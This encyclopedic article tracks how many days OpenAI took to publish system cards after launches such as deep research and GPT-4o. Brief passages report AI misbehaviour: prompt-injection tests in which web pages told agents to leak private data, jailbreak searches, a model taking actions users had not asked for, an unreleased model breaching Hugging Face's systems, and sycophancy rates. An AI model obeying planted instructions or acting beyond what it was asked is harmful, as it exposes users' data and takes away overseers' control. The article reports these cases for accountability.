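# OpenAI system cards published weeks after product launch

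## System cards and the order in which customers get a new OpenAI product

A system card is OpenAI's public report on how it tested a model or product for safety, how risky it judged the model or product to be, and what safeguards it built in. OpenAI usually publishes the card on launch day, but some cards have come late. The card for GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, appeared 87 days after the model was released in 2024. The card for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out multi-step research on the web, appeared 23 days after the feature launched in February 2025. Customers on the $200-a-month plan were using the feature during those 23 days.

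OpenAI says that it tested the product and reviewed it internally before any customer had access, and that the system card belongs with the wider release. Its critics answer that a paying customer is already a member of the public, so OpenAI should publish the card before anyone outside the company can use the product.

### What a card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is a good example. After a short introduction, it describes the training data, which included web pages, code, mathematics, images, audio, video, and material from partners such as the picture library Shutterstock. It then describes red teaming, in which people try to evade a system's safeguards or make it behave harmfully. OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. Ten people tested the first, unfinished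 version. In the fourth phase, 65 tested near-final versions through real-time conversations in the iPhone app.

OpenAI turned the red teamers' findings into scored tests. One measured how often the model refused to identify a stranger from a recording of their voice. An early version correctly refused 83% of the time, and the released version 98% of the time. The model also occasionally began imitating the user's own voice unprompted. To prevent this, OpenAI trained the model on a few preset voices and added a classifier, a second program that checks the audio as the model produces it and blocks any other voice. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voices. The card also rates the model's risk as low in three categories and borderline medium in the fourth, persuasion.

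OpenAI often writes an addendum for a new version or feature, which is a shorter document that extends an existing card. The April 2025 card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini has one addendum for the coding agent Codex and another for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI now collects all these documents on its *Deployment safety* site, where recent entries include an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

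OpenAI writes its own system cards and publishes them under the company's name. Outsiders contribute as red teamers and sometimes as independent assessors, but the company decides what goes in. Within OpenAI, the Preparedness team has been responsible for testing the most severe risks. Its current status is unclear. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, and that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains.

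The likely readers of a system card are safety researchers, journalists, regulators and businesses deciding whether to let their staff use a product. Probably few ordinary customers read a whole card. For Astra, OpenAI also published a seven-point summary, *Safety overview* (2026), which links to the full document at the end.

### Testing, deciding and publishing

OpenAI can test a product thoroughly and decide to release it based on results that only its own staff and contractors have seen. Publishing the system card is a separate step that OpenAI can take at any time or not at all, so a missing card doesn't show that the product went untested.

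Customers got GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and OpenAI published its system card on August 8. Red teamers kept testing the model, mainly its speech abilities, until late June. Some of the testing described in the card therefore took place after the release, though before most customers could use the new voice mode.

The sequence for deep research was different. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) reports that the company carried out safety testing, evaluations for severe risks and governance reviews before giving the product to Pro customers, then did further testing on selected risks before widening access. This is OpenAI's own account, published with the card.

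OpenAI published some of its findings about Astra before releasing the model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, 2026, 27 days before release, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had come to that conclusion only the night before. Two days before release, OpenAI's longer post, *Path to Astra* (2026), reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI saved the fuller account for the system card, which it published at launch. A blog post takes much less work than a system card, so these posts don't prove that OpenAI could have finished any particular card sooner, but they do show that it can make important findings public before it releases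 a model.

### The Preparedness Framework in February 2025

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 18, 2023), still applied when deep research launched. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI did not change it until April 2025.

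The policy concerns catastrophe, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the death or severe harm of many people. More ordinary failings, such as invented facts or leaks of personal information, fall outside it, although system cards cover those too. OpenAI tracked four categories of risk and rated each one Low, Medium, High or Critical. The line between Medium and High mattered most for releases:

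| Category | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much faster at key tasks, for instance more than twice as fast | Finds and builds valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Gives people who are already experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Gives anyone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat, or enables an expert to develop a new kind |
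| Persuasion | Produces content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches the effect of what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent" |
| Model autonomy | Chains varied actions together and acquires resources, such as server space, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Does open-ended, original machine-learning work that would be a significant step toward improving itself |

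OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the second rating was Medium or below in every category. It could keep developing a model rated High after safeguards, but not one rated Critical.

In a footnote to the 2023 text, OpenAI defined deployment as the whole "spectrum of ways of releasing a technology for external impact". That includes limited releases, such as those to one paid tier or an approved group, so the Medium-or-below rule applied to deep research from its first day on sale, when only Pro customers could use it. The deep research scorecard lists Medium, the highest rating the rule allowed, in all four categories. OpenAI also wrote in the 2023 text that restricting a model to trusted parties might itself work as a safeguard.

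The Preparedness team ran the tests and sent its evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints from across the company. In an update on its voluntary commitments on February 7, 2025, five days after deep research launched, OpenAI (2025) said this group evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. The group's chair forwarded the case to the leadership with proposed next steps. The chief executive or a designee made the decision, and the board of directors could reverse it. The group had no veto, because the leadership could decide without it.

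That procedure had no publication step, so OpenAI could complete its internal release process without a system card, whatever it had promised elsewhere about disclosure. Reports and decisions went to the board and, with redactions, to staff. The 2023 document mentions system cards only in passing, as one of OpenAI's existing safety practices.

OpenAI replaced this version on April 15, 2025. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), reduced the tracked categories to three (biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and moved persuasion to OpenAI's other policies. It also dropped the Low and Medium levels, and a model that reaches High can now be released once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

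Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be in force in early December 2026. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, the company told reporters that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). No third version seems to have followed, although OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, and when OpenAI announced the rating on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 version.

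### Who gets a product first

In February 2025, ChatGPT had a Free tier, a Plus tier at $20 a month and a Pro tier at $200 a month. It also had a Team plan for smaller organizations and an Enterprise plan for larger ones. When OpenAI releases a costly new feature in steps, it tends to start with Pro, then add Plus and Team, and then Enterprise and Free. Some products skip steps or open to several tiers at once. Access through the API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, can open on launch day or months later.

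Opening a product to successively larger groups of users in this way is called a staged rollout. OpenAI cites iterative deployment as the principle behind it, meaning that it releases systems gradually and learns from how people use them. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI already credited iterative deployment with helping it improve its safety infrastructure.

OpenAI can also stage access by criteria other than price. GPT-4o's advanced voice mode began as an alpha trial with a small group of users. With Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first, then widen access for defensive work through a program called Daybreak Blue. Approved testers come close to the "trusted parties" of the 2023 framework, whereas Pro subscribers qualify mainly by paying $200. Starting with Pro subscribers still limits the number of users, so the company has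 fewer people to monitor and less misuse to deal with if a safeguard fails. It also rations computing power, so it is often hard for outsiders to tell how much of a gap between tiers comes from caution and how much from limited capacity.

### Counting the lag

The lag of a system card is the number of days from the day ordinary customers could first use the product to the day OpenAI published the card. A card published on launch day, as Astra's was on September 3, 2026, has a lag of zero. Subscribers count as ordinary customers even if only one tier has access, but red teamers and invited testers do not.

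OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and published its system card 87 days later, on August 8. Much of the card concerns speech, and customers got the advanced voice mode later than the text version, so the gap for voice alone would be much shorter.

A system card's delay ends when OpenAI publishes the first version, even if the company keeps editing it. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six entries from the first month. In one, the company corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test, and in another it added an appendix on two sibling models.

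The delay between a product's launch and its system card depends on which release counts as the launch. Deep research reached Pro customers on February 2, 2025, and OpenAI published the system card on February 25, as it widened access to the cheaper paid plans. The card came out 23 days after the first customers got access, but on the same day as the wider release.

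## Deep research: 23 days between launch and system card

Deep research answers a user's question with a cited report in 5 to 30 minutes. The model searches the web, reads pages and any files the user has attached, and writes and runs Python code to do calculations or draw charts. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, with an automatic grader scoring its answers. Through this training, it learned to backtrack and try another approach when a search failed.

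OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), includes logs of several sessions. In one, a chemist asked how to predict the way glassy polymers take up gas mixtures. The model found an open-access article, noted that some equations might be images, considered opening the PDF instead, and then searched for a 1980 paper on the same subject. OpenAI estimated that this saved four hours.

Deep research ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI had published a system card for o1, its previous large reasoning model, but nothing comparable for o3. *Agents Go Deep*, an article published by the education company DeepLearning.AI around the time of the launch, noted that o3 was not yet public and that OpenAI had released no detailed information about how it built the system. The o3 and o4-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) came out on April 16, 73 days after customers began using the early version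 of o3 in deep research.

Customers could see that deep research was much more capable than o1. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, compared with 9.1% for o1. Deep research had a browser and Python during the test, which makes the comparison a little unfair to o1, but customers got those tools too, so 26.6% is the relevant figure for judging what they could do with the product.

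Web access also brings risks that a plain chatbot doesn't have. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions on a web page in the hope that a model reading the page will follow them. A model that reads hundreds of pages can also gather scattered details about a private person into one file. OpenAI knew about both problems before launch and, by its own account, did new safety work on them.

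### A card on Friday, none on Sunday

On January 31, 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and relatively cheap reasoning model, to Free, Plus, Team and Pro users and to selected API developers. In the safety section of the launch post, OpenAI (2025) described how it had tested the model and referred readers to a system card, dated the same day, for details. In the card, OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini Medium risk overall, with Medium in three categories and Low in cybersecurity.

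Two days later, OpenAI launched deep research without a system card. Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent* also places the announcement on a Sunday. Only Pro customers outside the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area could use it, and only on the ChatGPT website. Each customer got up to 100 queries a month. OpenAI said the limits were needed because deep research used a lot of computing power, and it planned to widen access in its usual order.

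So within three days OpenAI published a system card for the weaker system but not for the stronger one. The obvious difference between the launches is that o3-mini went to nearly every tier at once, while deep research went to one. That fits OpenAI's later explanation, but OpenAI had not stated any such rule in the deep research post, so readers that Sunday could only guess why there was no card.

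When deep research launched, one of its components already had a system card: a version of o3-mini that summarizes the main model's reasoning for the user. Readers learned about this second model from the deep research card, more than three weeks after launch.

### What OpenAI wrote about safety on launch day

OpenAI has edited the launch post several times. A copy saved on the evening of February 21, 2025 contains three sentences about safety from launch day and a four-sentence safety note dated February 3. We know the three sentences came first because Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, quoted them in a complaint that there was no system card. *We're in Deep Research* (2025), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced the complaint the same week.

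In its launch-day announcement, OpenAI described its plans for further testing at the end of the section on access, after explaining the computing costs. It wrote that over the coming weeks and months it would work on the technical infrastructure, monitor the release closely and conduct "even more rigorous testing". It said this matched its principle of iterative deployment. It added that Plus users would get deep research in about a month if "all safety checks continue to meet our release standards".

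The words "even more" and "continue" imply that OpenAI had already tested the product and that it had passed. But OpenAI didn't describe the tests, give a risk rating, or mention red teaming or a system card. Brundage couldn't tell from the wording whether red teaming had happened yet.

The rest of the post gives more detail about reliability. OpenAI warned that deep research sometimes invents facts, may struggle to tell authoritative information from rumors, and often fails to convey how uncertain it is. In a footnote, OpenAI said it had blocked several websites during one capability benchmark because the answers had leaked online. It gave no comparable detail about a safety test.

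The credits contain some indirect evidence of safety work. In the February 21 copy, OpenAI listed more than two dozen people under "Safety Systems". Two of them, Lama Ahmad and Troy Peterson, also appear in the o3-mini credits under external red teaming. This makes it more likely that testing had taken place, but customers couldn't learn from the credits what the testers found.

### The note of February 3

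The day after launch, OpenAI added its note near the bottom of the post. It contained four pieces of information:

- OpenAI had carried out safety testing, evaluations under the Preparedness Framework and governance reviews on the early version of o3, and had rated it Medium risk.
- It had run further tests on the risks that come with browsing the web, and had added new mitigations.
- It would keep testing and monitoring what it called "the current limited release".
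- It would publish its safety findings and safeguards in a system card "when we widen access to Plus users".

OpenAI also sent the same text to Mowshowitz as its formal statement, so this was the company's considered position.

The rating was the most useful addition. OpenAI linked the word "Medium" to the Preparedness Framework, in effect saying that it had followed its own release rule, but the note included no test results to support this.

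A single overall rating also doesn't show how a model scored in each category. Three days earlier, OpenAI had rated o3-mini Medium overall even though it scored Low in cybersecurity. Someone who read the o3-mini card and then the note could not tell whether the early o3 was also Low in cybersecurity or had moved up. OpenAI did not disclose until the February 25 card that it had moved up to Medium.

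The promise of a card was also new, and it was tied to the Plus release rather than to a date. OpenAI's launch-day forecast put that release in early March, conditional on safety checks. If a check had gone badly, OpenAI might have delayed the release, and under the note's terms the card could have been delayed too. Pro customers might then have kept using the product without a card just when there was something worrying to report. OpenAI instead widened access after 23 days, about a week ahead of its forecast.

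### Europe on February 5, the cheaper plans on February 25

On February 5, OpenAI opened deep research to Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, adding 32 countries. It did not publish a system card then, because it had tied the card's release to the Plus plan.

OpenAI recorded the change in one sentence directly above the February 3 note. The copy of the post saved on February 21, nineteen days after launch, had no further additions about safety, and its account of the testing was still seven sentences long.

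The card OpenAI published on Tuesday, February 25 is more than 30 pages long. The same day, the company began giving deep research to Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu (university) users. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Expands Access to Deep Research*, these customers got 10 queries a month, and the Pro limit rose from 100 to 120. Since launch, OpenAI had also added images with citations to reports and improved how the model handled uploaded files.

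The software developer Simon Willison linked to the card on his blog that day and quoted a passage about biological threats that he found "slightly unsettling". The card was harder to find from the launch post, where OpenAI's February 25 update is a single sentence announcing that all Plus users can use deep research and doesn't mention the card. As of December 2026, the February 3 note is still at the foot of the page, now labeled an "addendum" (to the blog post, not to a system card), and it still describes the card as forthcoming.

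In those first 23 days, deep research was limited to Pro subscribers, who each had 100 queries a month, as many as ten Plus subscribers later had combined. Restricting access to Pro probably reduced total use, but it did much less to restrain a single determined person with $200 to spend.

### Free users and the API

Free users waited until April 24, 2025, 81 days after launch. OpenAI made room for them with a cheaper, "lightweight" version of deep research that runs on a version of o4-mini, a smaller model whose card it had published eight days earlier. Engadget's *OpenAI's Deep Research tool is coming to free accounts* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the lightweight version as nearly as intelligent as the original, with shorter answers. Paying users got higher limits at the same time:

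| Date in 2025 | Pro | Plus, Team, Enterprise and Edu | Free | System card for deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | 100 queries a month | No access | No access | None |
| February 25 | 120 | 10 | No access | Published that day |
| April 24 | 250 | 25 | 5 | Public for 58 days |

Engadget gives the Pro limit before April 24 as 125, but AIwire and Willison reported 120 on the day OpenAI set it. The April figures for paying users combine the full and lightweight versions. A Plus subscriber, for instance, got 10 queries on the full version and 15 on the lightweight one, according to text quoted in *Does OpenAI API support the Deep Research model?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. ChatGPT switches to the lightweight version when the allowance for the full version runs out.

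Developers were the last to get access to deep research. OpenAI's API *Changelog* lists the two deep research models under June 24, 2025, although their version names contain the date June 26. By June 24, the deep research system card had been public for 119 days. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Deep research in the API, webhooks, and web search with o3*, that these were the same models ChatGPT users had. Developers could now start research tasks automatically from their own software, and they paid by the amount of text instead of drawing on a monthly allowance. The larger model cost $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

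## How OpenAI's other releases compare, 2024 to 2026

Late system cards are the exception at OpenAI. Of the 19 releases in the table below, 16 had a card on the first day. The other three were GPT-4o, deep research, and an update to ChatGPT's default model in October 2025.

In a few cases, OpenAI gave approved organizations access before ordinary customers. The table measures the lag from that earlier date. Measured from the day ordinary customers got access, those cards would be on time or early.

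| Release | First access | Who had access | System card or addendum | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | Free and paid ChatGPT users, developers | August 8, 2024 | 87 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | Plus and Team, some developers | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| Operator | January 23, 2025 | Pro, United States only | January 23, 2025 | 0 |
| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | Free, Plus, Team and Pro, some developers | January 31, 2025 | 0 |
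| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | Pro, outside most of Europe | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | Pro, paying developers | February 27, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o image generation | March 25, 2025 | Paid ChatGPT plans first | March 25, 2025 | 0 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | Plus, Pro and Team, developers | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
| Codex | May 16, 2025 | Pro, Team and Enterprise | May 16, 2025 | 0 |
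| ChatGPT agent | July 17, 2025 | Pro first, then Plus and Team | July 17, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro and Team, developers | August 7, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Instant update | October 3, 2025 | Users of ChatGPT's default model | October 27, 2025 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | Paid ChatGPT plans first | November 12, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | Paid ChatGPT plans first, developers | December 11, 2025 | 0 |
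| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 5, 2026 | ChatGPT customers | March 5, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 preview | June 26, 2026 | A small group of trusted partners | June 26, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Approved organizations, Plus by the next day | September 3, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 5, 2026 | Authorized security researchers | Linked from the launch post | Apparently 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 17, 2026 | Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu, developers | November 17, 2026 | 0 |

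The table covers only the best-known releases, so three in 19 is only a rough guide to how often cards are late. It omits GPT-4.1, which had no card, and GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI gave only a loose date. OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026), posted on May 7, that it had released GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. The table also omits two specialized models for vetted cybersecurity defenders: GPT-5.5-Cyber, which entered limited preview on May 7, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI released in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

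### GPT-4o and the promised scorecard

Customers could use GPT-4o with text and images from the first day. OpenAI wrote at launch that the model did not score above Medium in any category of the Preparedness Framework, but did not give the rating for each category.

OpenAI had promised those ratings in its 2023 framework, which said it would keep a frequently updated scorecard showing a model's risk in every tracked category, before and after safeguards. On July 24, more than ten weeks after launch, the GPT-4o page still had no scorecard. By July 26, OpenAI had added a section called "Risk Scorecard" near the bottom of the page. It contained a single rating for the whole model, Medium, both with and without safeguards.

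OpenAI explained there that the highest rating in any category sets the overall rating, so readers knew only that at least one category was Medium. This added little to OpenAI's launch-day statement. The new section was labeled "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the launch. If the label is right, OpenAI had decided the overall rating before any customer had access.

In early August, Zach Stein-Perlman, who kept a public record of AI companies' safety commitments, complained that this was not the scorecard OpenAI had promised and that the company had published nothing about how it had tested the model. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't decided whether GPT-4o was Low or Medium in some categories. He was most frustrated that OpenAI took credit for following its framework without admitting that it was behind. He wrote that it would probably have been fine if the company had acknowledged the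 delay and explained its plan.

OpenAI published the card five days later. Stein-Perlman added a note to his complaint saying that the card contained most of what he wanted, though he found it light on details about the tests for severe risks. His complaint probably didn't prompt the card, since a document of that size takes longer than five days to write. OpenAI may have been close to finishing it for weeks. The company noted in the card that outside red teamers were still testing the version for developers, so it hadn't waited for all the testing to end.

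The missing ratings were reassuring, since only persuasion had reached Medium, and only barely. OpenAI therefore had little to hide, and the delay looks more like slow paperwork than concealment. The borderline persuasion rating also fits Stein-Perlman's suspicion that OpenAI had struggled to settle one of the ratings, but doesn't prove it.

The speech features account for some of the 87-day delay. OpenAI opened advanced voice mode to a small group of Plus subscribers on July 30, nine days before it published the card. It began a general rollout to Plus subscribers in late September, so most people who used the new voice mode got access after the card was published.

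This is a weaker excuse for the text version, which customers had been using since May. OpenAI already had many of the text tests. To test speech, it turned their questions into audio with a speech synthesizer and, in most cases, scored a transcript of the answer. The card includes text results next to the speech results. On one set of requests for forbidden content, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time in text and 100% in speech.

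OpenAI could probably have published a shorter card on text and images in May and an addendum on speech in August. It took a similar approach in March 2025, when it launched image generation in GPT-4o and published an addendum to the existing card the same day.

### Operator and GPT-4.5: cards for Pro-only launches

OpenAI launched Operator ten days before deep research. Although OpenAI called it a research preview and offered it only to Pro subscribers in the United States, the company published a system card on launch day.

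OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and its system card together on February 27, 2025, two days after publishing the deep research card. It described GPT-4.5 as its largest model so far and offered it first to Pro subscribers and paying developers, then to Plus subscribers the following week.

These are the closest comparisons to deep research. All three products launched within five weeks, under the same version of the Preparedness Framework, and within ChatGPT all three were released to the $200 tier first. Operator's first release was even narrower than deep research's because it covered only one country. So OpenAI had no general practice of withholding a system card until Plus subscribers got access. It announced that arrangement for deep research the day after launch and doesn't seem to have applied it to the other two.

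Deep research's card may have taken longer than Operator's because OpenAI had more to write. Operator drew on GPT-4o, which already had a card, while deep research was the first product built on the full o3 model, so OpenAI had to describe a new model as well as a new product. Operator could also place orders and fill in forms for customers, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to explain its safeguards early.

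But GPT-4.5 was a new model too, and OpenAI had its card ready at launch. Most likely, OpenAI finished deep research before the documentation and chose not to wait. That would also explain why the card took only 23 days, since most of the work may already have been under way.

### Launch-day cards from o3 to GPT-5.4

For the rest of 2025, OpenAI published a system card on launch day for nearly every major release. The main qualification is that deep research customers were already using an early version of o3 when its card came out.

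OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that a card published on launch day can contain bad news. ChatGPT agent combined deep research's ability to write reports with Operator's ability to act on websites. OpenAI said in the card that it was treating the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry because it could not rule out that the product would help a novice cause severe harm.

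The card, which customers could read on the day the agent went on sale, also includes several scores that were worse than those of an earlier product, Operator. In one test, web pages contained hidden instructions to find private information and leak it. The agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the version of Operator that ran on o3. This test measured the model without the product's other protections, so real attacks would succeed less often. In another test, the agent correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for Operator.

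GPT-5's card also came out on launch day, but some customers had already used the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early A/B tests, in which a company gives some users a new version and compares their experience with everyone else's. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user too readily, was 69% lower than with GPT-4o among Free users and 75% lower among paying users.

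OpenAI therefore gave some ordinary customers answers from GPT-5 before it published the card, possibly without their knowledge. Companies often test new versions this way, usually on a small share of their users. OpenAI gave no dates for the tests. The table measures lag from the public launch, so even a model with a lag of zero may have been used outside OpenAI before its card was published.

OpenAI's next few documents were easier to write because they built on that card. The company published an addendum for GPT-5.1 in November. In December, it published *Update to GPT-5 System Card* on the same day as the GPT-5.2 launch post, explaining that its approach to safety was largely unchanged. *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), also published on time, covered a bigger change because the model was OpenAI's first general-purpose one with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity.

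Codex, another 2025 product, is harder to classify. OpenAI launched it with a system card addendum on May 16, when the agent had no internet access while it worked. On June 3, 18 days later, OpenAI let users turn on internet access, which exposed the agent to prompt injection, a risk OpenAI warned about in the feature's instructions. Because Codex already had a card, this change isn't comparable to launching a product without one.

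OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on October 21, 2025, and seems never to have published a separate system card for it, so there is no publication lag to measure. Its riskiest feature, an agent mode that could click and type on websites, came from ChatGPT agent, whose system card had been public for 96 days when Atlas launched.

### The October 2025 update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to better recognize and support people in distress. It published the safety results in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) 24 days later, a lag one day longer than the one for deep research.

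OpenAI had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts. It estimated that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior. The addendum compares the updated model with the August 15 version.

OpenAI's stated reason for the timing of the deep research card can't explain this delay. The company made the change to its default model, with no Pro-only stage and no later expansion of access that could have determined when to publish an addendum.

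The delay was also less serious. GPT-5 already had a card, in which OpenAI wrote that its tests for emotional dependency and distress were still immature and that it expected to share more soon. The update was supposed to make an existing product safer, whereas deep research gave customers new abilities. Someone counting only new products could reasonably omit this row, which would leave two late cards in the table.

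Still, OpenAI first reported the August version's scores on these tests in the addendum, after it had already replaced that version. Customers using the October version waited more than three weeks to see whether OpenAI's tests supported the improvement.

### Limited releases in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI gave several of its strongest models to approved organizations before ordinary customers. It published the cards at that first stage.

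The clearest example is GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. On June 26, OpenAI announced a limited preview in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) the same day. Only a small group of trusted partners had access. OpenAI said it had started with this group at the US government's request and had told the government who was taking part.

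OpenAI was still testing the GPT-5.6 models, as it had been with deep research, but this time it published a first system card with what it had and promised an updated one for general release. The update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), followed on July 9. If OpenAI opened the models to everyone that day as planned, the public had already had 13 days to read the first version.

The preview card was a full report. OpenAI wrote that it had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. It also disclosed that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for during coding tasks, although such actions remained rare. Outsiders started studying the card before they could use the models. Zvi Mowshowitz,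 in *GPT-5.6*, called it the best hint of what the models were like until general release.

Deep research and GPT-5.6 both began with a limited release while tests were still running, and OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks. The GPT-5.6 preview shows that a company can publish a card at that point and revise it later. This weakens the idea that a limited release is too early for a card, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had one ready for deep research on February 2, 2025.

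OpenAI published Astra's system card at launch, as it had promised. According to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went to a limited set of organizations that day and would reach paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that these first organizations belonged to the Daybreak program. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, an OpenAI manager announced the next day that the rollout had reached Plus, so the card came out about a day before Plus subscribers got access.

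Only authorized security researchers can use GPT-6 Cyber, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Cyber*, links to a system card, which suggests that OpenAI published the two together. If OpenAI had tied the card's release to Plus subscribers' access, as it did with deep research, it might never have had to publish the card, because it may never offer those subscribers the model.

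GPT-6.2 had a more ordinary launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17. Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got access the same day, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

OpenAI's practice for big launches changed little after February 2025. It had already published system cards on launch day for o1-preview, Operator and o3-mini, so the GPT-4.5 card looks like a return to its usual practice rather than a reform. Since deep research, none of the new products in the table has had a late card.

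OpenAI's handling of limited releases and small updates has changed more clearly. Operator was an early limited release with a card, and by 2026 OpenAI usually released its flagship models this way. It also documents minor versions more often. In November 2026, it listed an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra on its *Deployment safety* site, along with separate entries for October updates to GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In late September, it added an appendix about dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra, to the model's card.

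It's hard to tell how much of this was a response to criticism. By 2026, OpenAI's models had become much more dangerous if misused, and a California law requiring transparency reports took effect that January. Either could have led the company to publish earlier, even if it didn't regret how it handled deep research.

### Pro versions without their own cards

Critics also complain about gaps in what the cards cover for the Pro versions of OpenAI's models, which cost more and take longer to answer (Pro is also the name of a subscription tier). When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that the Pro version was its thinking model with extra computation running in parallel, and that it had not repeated the general safety tests because results for the ordinary version were "strong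 proxies". It made an exception for biology, where the ordinary model was close to the High threshold and extra computation could raise the score. The documents for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cover only the ordinary versions. Miles Brundage objected in the case of o3-pro that a system card should cover the whole system, not only the model inside it. Two outside researchers provided some evidence for his view when they ran GPT-5.2 Pro on a biology benchmark by mistake, in place of the ordinary version, and noticed that it scored considerably higher. OpenAI's argument is reasonable for tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, but weaker for tests of its capabilities, which extra computation is meant to increase. OpenAI seems to accept part of this point, since it wrote in the GPT-5.5 card, as quoted by the website 4o4-ai, that it tests the Pro version separately "in certain cases" where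 the extra computation could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. These gaps don't change the lags in the table.

### Google, xAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's competitors have also published cards late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on March 25, 2025. Paying subscribers could use it at once and free users within days, but Google argued that its safety report could wait until the model left the experimental stage. It published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, a delay close to the one for deep research. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published its card 42 days later, on August 20. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was among those who publicly criticized xAI for launching without a card. Anthropic has a better record on timing. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a system card on February 24, 2025,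 the day before OpenAI published the one for deep research. On April 7, 2026, it published a 244-page card alongside Claude Mythos Preview, according to the website NCT, although it gave the model only to a restricted group that included more than 40 partner companies. OpenAI did the same for the GPT-5.6 preview 80 days later. Anthropic's cards also tend to be fuller. Mowshowitz called the GPT-5.6 card a light read by comparison and noted that it lacked many things Anthropic includes.

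## OpenAI's position: test before any release, publish when access widens

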